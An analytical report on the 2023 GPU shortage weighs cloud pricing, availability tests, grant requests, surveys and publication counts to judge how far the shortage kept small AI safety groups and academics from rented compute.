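The example is also large for safety research. A lab that needed one server for six hours would have paid $590 at AWS's list price, which most grants could cover. It would have struggled to find an available server or get a quota for one.

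### A year or a month

On its sales page, SF Compute made its own comparison for a much larger cluster, of 1,024 H100s with fast networking. It claimed that every other provider would require a contract of at least a year, at about $25 million, while SF Compute would rent out the same cluster for a month for about $2.5 million. The page is undated but probably from the autumn of 2023, because it describes one cluster as running and a second, Bay Bridge, as a few months away, and *Bay Bridge by SF Compute*, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, gave December as the expected date for it.

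The one-year contract works out to about $2.80 per GPU-hour and the one-month contract to about $3.35. The shorter contract costs a fifth more per hour but only a tenth as much in total, so the one-year contract is cheaper only for a customer who needs the cluster for ten months or more. At these rates, a single eight-GPU server would cost about $195,000 for a year and $19,500 for a month.

SF Compute was selling access by the month, so it had an interest in making year-long contracts look bad, though admitting that its hourly price was higher makes it more credible. Its claim about "every other provider" is harder to accept, since FluidStack was taking reservations for a week or a month, though perhaps not for 1,000 GPUs at once. The claim better fits the terms of Voltage Park, another new seller, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb. DeepLearning.AI's *More Cloud GPUs on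 the Way* reports that in late 2023 Voltage Park offered up to eight GPUs by the hour from $1.89 each, up to 248 on a short lease and up to 4,088 on a year's lease, so a customer who wanted 1,024 would have needed the year's lease.

Those terms would have suited a small safety group well, because renting a single server required no commitment. But Voltage Park served selected startups first and planned to admit nonprofits and research institutions later.

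SF Compute's prices also show how hard it was to sell short rentals cheaply. In July 2023 its founders were offering H100s for under $2 an hour without a long commitment, but its later sales page lists a price about two-thirds higher.

### What AWS had available

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from customers who had trouble or from companies with GPUs to sell. The research firm TechInsights measured availability more directly by checking every hour for a week which accelerators (chips designed to speed up this kind of calculation, including GPUs) AWS had available in which regions. In *Cloud Accelerators Are Abundant; Just One GPU is in Scarce Supply*, TechInsights reported that AWS's accelerators were generally widely available in many regions and only the H100 was hard to get. It advised customers who wanted H100s to reserve them in advance.

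This is better evidence than an anecdote because TechInsights checked systematically, at all hours and across regions, and didn't rely on anyone's memory. It also wasn't trying to rent the machines out. It found a shortage where everyone else reported one, so the method could evidently detect scarcity. TechInsights' *AWS NVIDIA shortages demonstrate need for custom silicon* uses the same results to argue that clouds should design their own chips, but the finding doesn't depend on that argument.

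TechInsights' summary doesn't give a date for the test, but it probably took place between late 2023 and the spring of 2024. It can't be earlier than the summer of 2023, when AWS launched its H100 servers, and the summary was online by May 2024. TechInsights' *Huge accelerator capacity headlines do not compute*, which seems to be an earlier report in the same series, refers to the first quarter of 2024 as still to come. Waits for H100s were already falling by February 2024, so TechInsights may have been measuring the end of the shortage. Its results can't refute the reports from April 2023, when AWS customers were waiting for A100s and older chips.

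The evidence from the worst months is mixed. In August 2023 Astria's founder, Alon Burg, said that the GPUs best suited to his product were fully booked at AWS at peak times, around 11 a.m. on the US East Coast, so he had to use more powerful and more expensive ones. Some of AWS's GPUs did run out, then, but only for part of the day. Unlike Astria, a research group can avoid the peak by running its experiments at night. Some of the companies in *Nvidia Chip Shortages* were already moving their less urgent work to the hours when the most GPUs were free.

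"Accelerators" is also a broad category. At AWS it covered the A100, the older V100 from 2017, smaller GPUs for running finished models, and Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips. A lab can't always swap one for another. Kapoor, who was selling Trainium, said that moving a program to it could take as little as changing two lines of code, but WIRED noted that adapting programs to Amazon's chips had traditionally been a chore. A researcher told Pascal that the V100 makes training difficult because it can't handle bfloat16, the number format that most large models use. It still worked for running models that someone else had trained. GPU cloud executives told Pascal that the A10G, a cheaper Nvidia GPU, had been more than enough for running trained models until ones the size of Llama 2 70B were released.

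A safety research group's access to suitable GPUs therefore depended heavily on the type of experiment. A group reading the activations of a small open model, or running attacks on one, could often use an older GPU, and by late 2023 it could probably rent one from AWS without waiting. Fine-tuning a small model could work on an A100. It is harder to judge whether a group could get a full node of A100s, because TechInsights reported on accelerators in general, and an eight-GPU server is harder to find than a single small GPU. Anyone who needed H100s, or several linked nodes, faced the same obstacles as the startups. AWS did begin selling short H100 reservations at the end of October 2023 (AWSInsider, 2023), and Vantage's *How AWS is Using Capacity Blocks to Alleviate the GPU Shortage* used Jonas's 64 GPUs as its example of who would benefit.

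TechInsights also made a stronger claim, that cloud companies weren't fully using their accelerators in 2023. According to Data Center Dynamics, the firm counted 878,000 accelerators that did seven million GPU-hours of work and brought in $5.8 billion. Those numbers can't all be right, because they would mean that each accelerator worked for eight hours in the entire year and that customers paid over $800 an hour. If "million" should be "billion", the accelerators were busy about 91 percent of the time, which would suggest a shortage. The hourly test at AWS is much stronger evidence that small groups could rent GPUs.

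## First-hand reports: labs and nonprofits looking for chips

The people who complained most loudly about finding GPUs in 2023 were running companies or trying to start one. Safety groups described their constraints that year mainly in annual reviews and funding requests, and they usually cited a lack of money.

### A professor and a software company

Eric Jonas taught computer science at the University of Chicago until June 2023, when he left to raise money for an AI drug discovery company. He had already found it frustrating to get GPUs for university projects, and he was shocked to find it just as hard for a startup, according to Deccan Herald. Jonas, who wanted 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, said there was "literally no capacity."

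He thought about using older chips or setting up his own data centre. A friend had a machine for mining Bitcoin, but adapting its chips to AI looked like more trouble than it was worth. By August he was asking friends at equipment makers and trading firms whether they had any GPUs to spare. The article doesn't mention whether he found any.

Jonas did no better as a founder than he had as a professor, which counts against the idea that sellers were turning away academics in particular. "No capacity" could mean that every machine was taken, or that nobody would rent out 64 GPUs for an afternoon. The second is at least as likely, since Lambda had H100s that summer for customers who would reserve them.

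Jean Paoli, chief executive of the document-analysis startup Docugami, spent about a year looking for GPUs. He called everyone he knew in the industry. The company tried to reduce the number of GPUs its software needed, and two of its scientists used old video gaming chips. Paoli also considered moving GPUs from research and development to the product. Around the beginning of August 2023, Docugami got the computing power it needed through ACCESS, a programme run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

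Docugami had won an NSF grant before, which may have helped. Still, its case is some evidence against the claim that the shortage shut researchers out, because a public science programme supplied GPUs to a software company that had struggled to get enough elsewhere. University labs could presumably apply too. But one successful application can't show how many others failed or how long applicants typically waited.

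Some engineers at Hebbia, the startup whose chief executive had joined a four-month waitlist, put a server with less efficient GPUs in a closet at the company's Manhattan office and used it for smaller projects. They kept the door shut because the server was noisy. A small safety group could do the same more easily than most startups, since its experiments usually fit on one server.

These cases are good evidence that some people with modest needs had to improvise when they looked for GPUs, but they don't reliably show how often this happened. Journalists writing about a shortage look for people who have suffered from it, so a graduate student who rented two A100s without trouble is unlikely to appear in their stories.

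### How San Francisco Compute started

Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski both helped run a programme called AI Grant before founding their own startup. They wanted to train a model but found that they would have to pay several million dollars up front for a long commitment. Their startup had raised less than $1 million, according to *Inside the hunt for AI chips*, an August 2023 column from The Verge.

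This seems to be the same search that Conrad described to Latent Space in 2025, although he remembered a music model and A100s, while the column mentions a language model and H100s.

In a short memo dated 22 July, Gajewski and Conrad (2023) proposed that startups buy a cluster together. Each startup would own a share of the GPUs, and a scheduler (a program that decides whose job runs when) would give it computing time in proportion to that share. Startups could use their time in bursts, so one that would otherwise have run 128 A100s for a month could run 512 for a week, using about the same number of GPU-hours, and have its model three weeks sooner. The scheduler would give idle GPUs to whoever had work to run.

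The founders also considered buying 10 percent more GPUs than the members needed, so that a friend who wanted a couple of nodes for a small experiment could have them at a good price. This would have raised the hourly price by 10 percent, from about $1.75 to $1.93, because someone has to pay for the spare GPUs while they sit idle. Small safety groups tend to need a couple of nodes at short notice.

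Gajewski and Conrad wrote the memo for startups, but by the time they announced the project on Hacker News nine days later, they were also offering it to researchers. The announcement, posted by flaque, claimed that no cloud provider would sell $100,000 of computing power for just a couple of weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 150 H100s running continuously for two weeks, so the claim concerns much larger jobs than most safety experiments. FluidStack's short reservations may have been an exception even then.

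Deccan Herald reported that hundreds of founders, graduate students and research organisations wrote in. This is the best evidence in these accounts that researchers, as well as startups, wanted short rentals and weren't getting them on terms they liked. But the newspaper didn't break the number down, so it's unclear how many were researchers, and sending a message takes little effort. San Francisco Compute was also offering H100s at about a quarter of the price the Verge columnist had heard AWS was charging, so some of the people who wrote may already have had GPUs and wanted cheaper ones.

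At that point the founders had no GPUs to rent out. They had only a vendor's promise of access to 512 H100s in about a month, and they wouldn't name the vendor in case someone else bought the chips first. Conrad told The Verge that almost everyone he knew had dealt with a provider that failed to deliver on time, and that buyers had begun asking for photographs and serial numbers.

Conrad also made the most dramatic claim about research, saying that he and Gajewski had realised that, without their project, "a good portion of scientific institutions in the country will just pause their research". The column adds that he had been hearing from academics as well as startups, and there is no reason to doubt that. However, his claim was a prediction, and he didn't name an institution that had paused anything. He was also looking for customers while borrowing to pay for a cluster that would cost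 about $24 million. His prediction seems much too strong for whole institutions, since most of their research doesn't need H100s. It's more believable for individual projects that needed a large cluster for a few weeks.

The memo, the Hacker News announcement, the two press articles and the podcast interview all draw on Conrad and Gajewski's experience, so they are one startup's account of clouds refusing short contracts rather than five independent pieces of evidence. The startup's founders also went on to sell the remedy.

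Some startups had investors who could find GPUs for them. Index Ventures arranged with Oracle to give its youngest companies free use of A100s and H100s, and two companies were about to start using them that August. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross announced a cluster of more than 2,500 H100s for startups they had invested in. Safety groups had no investors, so they depended on funders, mentors and donated computing power instead.

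### What safety groups said they lacked

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, came closest to making the startups' complaint. In 2023 he was supervising 11 full-time researchers outside the company, three at universities (Oxford, University College London and New York University) and eight from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave the group a grant, wrote that Perez had told him they were "majorly bottlenecked on compute/API credits". His comment appears on *4 different projects*, a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects.

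The projects relied heavily on companies' models, so this may not have been an effect of the GPU shortage. In one, Perez's group was testing whether arguments written by GPT-4 could help Anthropic's model Claude answer questions that were too hard for it. Another examined whether the reasoning a model writes down is how it actually reaches its answer. One test is to insert a mistake into the reasoning, have the model continue from there and see whether its answer changes. The researchers had to repeat this many times at different points in the reasoning, and each repetition used some of their computing budget.

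Perez's group could not have rented GPT-4 from a GPU cloud, because OpenAI kept the model's weights private. The group needed money or free credits, and Aschenbrenner tried to get both. With the money, two of Perez's projects had become conference submissions by 24 October 2023, and Aschenbrenner was giving the group his remaining $200,000. That is about what one H100 server would have cost for a year at the rates San Francisco Compute attributed to its competitors, so the group could have met a minimum commitment of one server for a year if it had needed one.

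Gabriel Mukobi asked for much less, about $5,000, to test how AI systems might fail to coordinate with each other. He planned to do this during a summer research fellowship. Manifund's *[Funded] Gabriel Mukobi Summer Research* includes his calculation. He expected to run 12 experiments with 1,024 data points each and 8,192 tokens per data point, or about 100 million tokens. At 4.5 cents per thousand tokens for GPT-4, this would cost $4,530. Like Perez, he faced a price barrier, and with less money he would run fewer experiments or use worse models. He found funding elsewhere.

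MATS had 60 researchers in its summer 2023 programme. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, says that a lack of funding limited how many people the programme could take, and that mentors' time was also short. One participant praised a mentor for getting the team access to more models and "lots of compute budget". As with startups, access depended partly on who you knew, but this mentor got the team a budget, whereas founders had used their contacts to get ahead in a queue.

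FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that does safety research and supports other groups, also named money and people as its limits. In December 2023 it had enough funding to hire one or two more technical staff but wanted to hire up to five, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It also wanted to support more research projects, but its researchers and engineers had too little time. The overview briefly mentions that FAR.AI had set up its own computing cluster for its staff and partner organisations. This might explain why FAR.AI had no complaint about renting chips, but the overview gives no reason for building the cluster, so it's unclear whether FAR.AI had trouble with cloud providers beforehand.

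CoreWeave donated computing power to EleutherAI for the 2023 study of sparse autoencoders, which shows that at least one sought-after seller was still willing to set aside capacity for research. It doesn't prove that a less well-known group could have rented the same machines.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), with its shared cluster, was well placed to notice if researchers couldn't rent GPUs. Its review of 2023, *AISN #28*, introduces the cluster by explaining that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models. CAIS's usual reason for offering the cluster, that such models are expensive and difficult to run, would have applied in any year. When CAIS did write about the chip shortage, in *AISN #30* in early 2024, it described AI developers who couldn't buy enough chips.

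Safety researchers had trouble getting computing power even before the shortage. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you*, a forum post that appears to predate it, tried to gauge demand for a shared cluster for academic and independent researchers. It describes safety groups outside industry as struggling to get computing power and spending many hours of researchers' time managing small numbers of servers. People who heard the same complaint in the summer of 2023 could easily have attributed this older problem to ChatGPT.

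Some sellers may have been willing to negotiate. In a comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 post about the lack of money for safety research, a reader advised safety groups to bargain harder with suppliers because they could often get substantial discounts on things like cloud computing. That would be surprising if clouds were turning customers away, but the commenter may have meant cloud services in general, and H100s were probably the last thing a cloud would discount in 2023.

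Perez and FAR.AI both explained what was holding them back in 2023. Neither mentioned a shortage of GPUs to rent, or a cloud that refused to serve them or insisted on a contract they couldn't sign. Nearly all the specific complaints from safety researchers that year were about price, including the price of using models that no GPU cloud could offer. This seriously weakens the claim that the shortage shut small safety groups out of rented computing power.

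This evidence doesn't refute the claim, because these documents are also a biased sample. People who write to a donor ask for things that money can buy. If a student gave up on an experiment in June because no A100s were free, and then designed a new one around GPT-4, the funding request would describe only the second experiment and ask for API credits. Still, a group that could rent GPUs only by the year would have had a good reason to tell its donors, since it would have needed a much larger grant.

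### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The safety researchers who complained most publicly about a lack of GPUs worked at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

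Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team never got close to that share. OpenAI gave its teams a computing budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for projects that came up between budgets. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its flex requests, even though the team was using far less than the promised 20 percent.

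Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. The company didn't respond to his request for comment. But Leike had made the same complaint under his own name a few days earlier. In posts on X about his resignation, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

It's harder to establish that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined it. According to one source, the company never told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. In the last case, OpenAI could have given the team 1 or 2 percent in the first year and still kept its word. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the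 company got more GPUs. None of this explains why managers kept refusing requests from a team they had publicly described as vital.

Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever, a board member who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments about GPUs. Another source disagreed about the timing and said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

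If the five are right, the team's access was getting worse while the market was getting better. Waits for H100s had fallen by more than half by the end of February 2024, yet Leike wrote in May that the work had been getting harder over the "past few months". Changes in who had influence at OpenAI can explain that, but changes in the supply of chips can't.

Chips were scarce inside OpenAI too. In the summer of 2023, according to *Inside the hunt for AI chips*, Altman said that limited computing power would delay the wide release of an image-capable version of ChatGPT until the following year. Any GPU that the Superalignment team used was unavailable for OpenAI's products. Paoli had weighed the same trade-off on a much smaller scale at Docugami, where he had considered moving GPUs from research to the product.

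The Superalignment team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. While a university lab might face a waitlist or a year-long contract, OpenAI already had the machines, and its managers decided who could use them. Any group that shares a cluster has to make the same decision. Gajewski and Conrad's answer was to give every member a fixed share, enforced by a scheduler, whereas the Superalignment team had to keep asking for computing power.

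## Surveys and publication counts: how many researchers were held back

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) surveyed the users of its free computing cluster. Of the labs that replied, 70 percent said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it significantly sped up their research, according to CAIS's review of the year. This seems to be the only survey that asked safety researchers about computing power during the shortage.

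CAIS doesn't give the number of replies. Impala, a website that summarises charities' tax filings, repeats the two percentages from the 2023 filing, also without the number of replies, but attributes them to researchers instead of labs. The difference matters because the cluster had about 200 users on 63 projects, and one lab can have many users. Ten replies could produce a split of 70 to 30, in which case a single lab answering differently would move the result by ten points.

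A bigger problem is that CAIS surveyed only groups that had applied for free GPUs and received them. Groups that could easily rent two A100s had less reason to apply, and the survey left out groups that CAIS had turned away or that had never heard of the cluster. Respondents presumably wanted the free GPUs to continue, so they had a reason to describe them as essential. No lab seems to have said that the cluster made little difference, although CAIS may not have offered that answer.

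The wording is also ambiguous, since a project that was impossible "in its current scope" might have gone ahead with a smaller model or fewer runs. The answers don't show what obstacles the labs would have faced if they had looked for GPUs elsewhere. A doctoral student with no budget depends on free GPUs even when cloud companies have thousands of idle machines. To measure the effect of the shortage, CAIS would have needed to ask whether the labs had tried to rent GPUs in 2023, and what had stopped them.

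### Surveys of AI researchers in general

Other surveys covered the AI field more broadly. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, questioned natural language processing (NLP) researchers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States and published the results in a 2023 report led by Micah Musser and in Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues' *Resource Democratization* (2024). Both publications use the same answers, as CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* materials confirm, so they count as one piece of evidence. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked academics which GPUs they could use and for how long.

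| Survey | Who replied | When they replied | When the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 312 NLP researchers, about a quarter of them in industry | July 2021 | June 2023 |
| CSET | 410 AI researchers in the US, plus 123 who answered only in part | Mostly June 2022 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 50 academics at 35 institutions, mostly PhD students | April 2024 | October 2024 |

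Two of these surveys came out in 2023, but researchers answered them before ChatGPT was released, so they aren't evidence about the shortage. Khandelwal and colleagues sent out their survey when the shortage was already easing.

Lee and colleagues asked whether a lack of computing power had kept people from running experiments that were important to one of their projects in the past year. In July 2021, 16 months before ChatGPT came out, 57.4 percent said it had and 36.2 percent said it hadn't. The figure for the field was probably lower, because people who feel short of GPUs are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. The same bias applies to the later surveys.

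GPUs were very unevenly distributed. Of the 229 people who gave a number, 62 percent had fewer than eight, which is less than one full server. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they had 86 percent of all the GPUs in the survey. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that people in industry generally had significantly more GPUs than academics, though a few did. Researchers at small companies had some of the lowest GPU counts but the least trouble running their experiments, so a low count does not necessarily mean that someone had too few for their work.

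CSET's survey is the main source for the claim that talent limits AI research more than computing power does. CSET asked researchers about the project they thought had contributed most to their field in the past five years. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy more or better computing power.

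These answers don't rule out considerable hardship. In the same survey, 76 percent said they had revised a project at least "sometimes" in the past two years because they lacked computing power, and only 43 percent had never rejected a project for that reason. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people, but a researcher can be short of all three. The sample may also be unrepresentative. CSET drew up a list of about 31,000 researchers, and if it wrote to all of them, fewer than one in 50 replied.

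Researchers also differed in ways the averages don't show. Those who used the most computing power worried most about getting enough of it in future, and the academics among them worried more than anyone. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like large experiments may have chosen work that needs a lot of computing power.

The survey is weakest on language models, which a lot of safety research in 2023 used. Although 143 respondents worked on NLP in some form, too few of them were language modellers for Gelles and colleagues to draw strong conclusions. In an opinion piece for The Hill, Musser urged commentators to make proposals that suited the whole AI field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That description fitted the field CSET had surveyed in June 2022, but it soon went out of date. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model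 Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Llama. These papers grew from 2 percent of those accepted at eight leading AI conferences in 2022 to 10 percent in 2023 and 35 percent in 2024. CSET's result is therefore a poor guide to how researchers felt even a year later, when many more of them had moved into work on foundation models.

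Many academics were still not fully satisfied with their access to GPUs in April 2024. Khandelwal and colleagues asked them to rate it from 1 to 5, and 66 percent chose 3 or lower. A 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so some of these complaints were fairly mild. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 10 percent had access to H100s.

Some of them did have to wait for GPUs, but in their own university's queue. One said it could take two or three days to get any, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines. Forty-one percent said their institution's cluster couldn't run a job across several nodes. Conditions varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

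Four GPUs for a few days would be enough for a typical safety experiment but far too little to train a large model from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia on four A100s would take 41 days with standard settings. They cut this to 18 days by testing combinations of methods for saving time and memory. The shorter run would use 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the original. Some academic groups were therefore short of know-how as well as GPUs.

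### Counts of models and papers

Besides surveys of what researchers felt they lacked, there are counts of what they published. These counts show that the gap between universities and companies opened long before 2023.

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) traced the divide in AI research to 2012, when deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, unexpectedly succeeded. Using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, they found that large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their participation in the major AI conferences after 2012, while less prestigious universities fell behind. They attributed the split between large companies and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing power. A student at a lower-ranked university might well have lacked GPUs in 2018, five years before the shortage, as well as in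 2023.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, counted models instead of papers. From about 650 notable models, mostly ones that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time, they selected the quarter that used the most computing power for their period. Academic labs produced around 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent by the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working without outside partners produced 81 percent. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared that year, industry labs alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. Nearly all of this shift happened before ChatGPT came out, so the shortage can't have caused it.

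The causes that Besiroglu and colleagues give also predate the shortage. Universities have less money and rarely employ the engineers who keep large clusters running. Many leading industry labs belong to companies that own data centres or partner with cloud providers. Academics also have wider interests, some of which don't need many GPUs, so they build a small share of large models partly by choice.

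Academics kept studying large models, however. Hao and colleagues' collection of papers from 2022 to 2024 includes 4,851 papers on foundation models from universities and 1,425 from companies. This fits with the earlier counts because most academics study models that others have trained. Only 13 percent of the papers dealt with training a model from scratch, and researchers used Meta's Llama models most often.

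Some small safety groups work on downloaded models, a practice that also began before the shortage. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, the number of papers studying BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

### What researchers needed and what they used

Hao and colleagues found that the number of GPUs used per project stayed steady from 2022 to 2024, with most projects using between one and eight. In their survey of 229 first authors, about half or more of the projects each year used one to four. The A100 was the most common GPU.

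Steady GPU use could mean that researchers had what they needed, or that they wanted more every year and had to make do with the same few machines. This is one reason a survey of needs and a count of GPUs can give opposite impressions even when both are accurate.

The growth in papers makes it unlikely, though, that researchers were generally unable to get GPUs. If the typical project used about as many GPUs as before, and there were many times more projects, researchers as a group must have used far more GPUs in 2024 than in 2022. The median project in the survey took about four months, and conferences take several more to review a paper, so many 2024 papers must rest on experiments run in 2023. Some of the growth came from companies and from researchers who only used an API, but academics wrote most of the papers.

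Researchers' hardware also improved during this period. According to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading NLP conferences, the A100 and similar chips became dominant in 2023, after years in which the older V100 was the most common. H100s began to appear only in 2024 and 2025 and were still in the minority. The share of papers that used only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5 percent in 2020 to 35.9 percent in 2025.

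All of these figures are incomplete. Only about one in six of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected gave the number of GPUs. For 140 papers that did, they compared that number with what the first author told them, and found that 46 percent of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15 percent had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs ran experiments that were left out of the paper. In the NLP study, the share of papers that named both the model and number of GPUs rose from about 15 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025, so part of the trend may reflect a change in who reports their hardware.

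Dropped projects are missing from these counts too. Hao and colleagues came closest to studying failures when they collected papers rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, but these were still finished projects. On average, the rejected papers had used fewer GPUs than the accepted ones, though the two groups overlapped heavily.

### The gap after the shortage

The gap between universities and companies outlasted the shortage. In 2024 companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models and Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Some of those models may have come from work done in 2023, when GPUs were scarce. But the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months, and few university budgets could keep up with that even when GPUs are easy to rent. The paper's data on academics' own hardware appears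 to come from Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, and so to date from April 2024.

The US government is trying to narrow the gap with shared resources. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run the National AI Research Resource, a planned service that would give researchers computing power. The current award for ACCESS, the programme through which Docugami got its computing power in 2023, is due to end in 2027. When CSET asked researchers in 2022 what the government could usefully provide, 325 chose grants and 268 chose computing power, perhaps partly because a grant can pay for either people or GPUs.

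### How much of the harm the shortage caused

Nobody asked the same kind of researchers the same question before and during the shortage, so the surveys don't give a percentage for the harm it caused. In the 2021 survey, 57 percent of respondents had missed experiments, and in the 2024 survey, 66 percent gave a rating of 3 or lower. The nine-point difference can't be attributed to the shortage, because the questions were different and the 2021 group included people in industry, while the 2024 group was small and entirely academic. Khandelwal and colleagues describe their result as similar to the earlier one.

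Eighty-five percent of the respondents in April 2024 had no budget for cloud computing, so they can't have lost much to a cloud waitlist. On this basis, only about one academic in seven was directly exposed to cloud companies' rationing. The rest typically relied on their university's machines, which cost less over time. A server with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from AWS for five years, according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

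That estimate could be too low. In CSET's 2022 survey, 82 percent of academics used machines at their own institution, but only 46 percent used nothing else, so perhaps half used a cloud at least some of the time. The two surveys probably measured different things, which would explain the fall from about half to 15 percent. Cloud companies often give academics discounts or free credits, and a researcher who relies on credits can use the cloud without having a budget for it. It's less likely, but possible, that high prices and long contracts during the shortage had driven academics out of the cloud by 2024.

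Universities were also buying GPUs in a seller's market, so some probably received new machines late. This may partly explain why so few academics had H100s in April 2024. But H100s were still in the minority in NLP papers in 2025, when they were much easier to get. Price is at least as good an explanation, since Khandelwal and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and an A100 at $19,000.

Most of the harm to academic AI research therefore seems to come from a lack of money and engineers that predated the shortage. The shortage probably added only a small part. It may have severely harmed the few groups that depended on rented machines and needed H100s or several linked nodes, but nobody has counted those groups.

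None of these surveys separately counts safety researchers whom cloud providers turned away. CAIS's respondents had all received GPUs, and the forum poll about a shared cluster for alignment researchers appears to predate the shortage. The closest category in Hao and colleagues' data is security, which includes research on attacks against models. The median GPU count was lower for security papers than for others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and could reflect either modest needs or poor access.

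Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports a survey in which AI practitioners named the biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Thirty percent chose problems with human feedback, and 15 percent chose computing power and other resources. Prolific sells human feedback, so it had an interest in the result. The survey also covered AI practitioners in general, not specifically safety researchers looking for GPUs.

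Nonprofits are almost entirely missing from the broader surveys. Of CSET's 410 complete replies, 408 came from people who said they worked in academia, industry or government, and Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only academics. Nonprofits usually have no university cluster, so cloud providers' terms should have affected them more than they affected academics.

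## Grant and cluster records: what funders rented, bought and shared

Few nonprofits answered the surveys, but some published other records. Funders publish lists of their grants, and organisations that run shared clusters publish rules and manuals for users. Readers can use these documents to work out which safety groups got GPUs through a funder, when, and on what terms, but rarely why.

### Hofvarpnir Studios

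In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,443,540 over three years to Hofvarpnir Studios, a small organisation that ran computers for safety researchers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a major funder of AI safety research. The grant was for a computing cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). These details come from *Hofvarpnir Studios* (2022), an entry in the grants database of Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy's own entry has almost the same wording. Neither entry lists any hardware or gives a reason for the grant beyond the funder's interest in risks from AI.

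Nova DasSarma, one of Hofvarpnir's founders, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2022 that the project began with an Nvidia 3090 her co-founder had bought mostly to play a video game. Friends who did safety research were so short of computing power that they connected to her home desktop to use the card. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund then paid for the first proper machines, and Open Philanthropy's money was for expansion.

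One of DasSarma's reasons for the project was a shortage like the one in 2023. Just before conference deadlines, she said, "all the compute's gone", and researchers couldn't get Amazon's P4d servers, which hold eight A100s each. So safety researchers already couldn't find free machines at busy times five months before ChatGPT's release.

Hofvarpnir bought its hardware. The team ordered the parts for its first machines separately and tried to assemble them. One rack was a centimetre narrower than advertised, so they had to take the faceplate off a machine to make it fit. DasSarma called starting this way a "pretty big mistake" because it took so much time. For later expansions, Hofvarpnir preferred an integrator, a company that delivers complete servers in standard units.

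The cluster can't have been large. DasSarma put the price of an A100 at about $24,000, so the entire Open Philanthropy grant would have bought 60 of them, with nothing left for servers, space or staff. Both founders had full-time jobs elsewhere (DasSarma at Anthropic), and they were trying to hire a junior engineer.

Hofvarpnir stretched its money by pooling GPUs that labs already had. DasSarma guessed that a lab might use its own machines only half the time. Hofvarpnir connected some of these machines to its own cluster and wrote software to schedule jobs across all of them, so that Steinhardt could run an experiment on CHAI's computers when CHAI wasn't using them.

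Suppose that five researchers have one GPU each and that each uses it a fifth of the time. A researcher who wants to run five day-long experiments needs five days on her own GPU. If the five GPUs are in a pool and everyone's needs are independent, on average about three of the other four are free, and she can finish in two days without anyone buying another GPU. The limitation, which DasSarma acknowledged, is that GPUs in different buildings don't have a fast connection between them. A pool like this can run many small jobs at once, but it can't combine all its GPUs efficiently for one big job.

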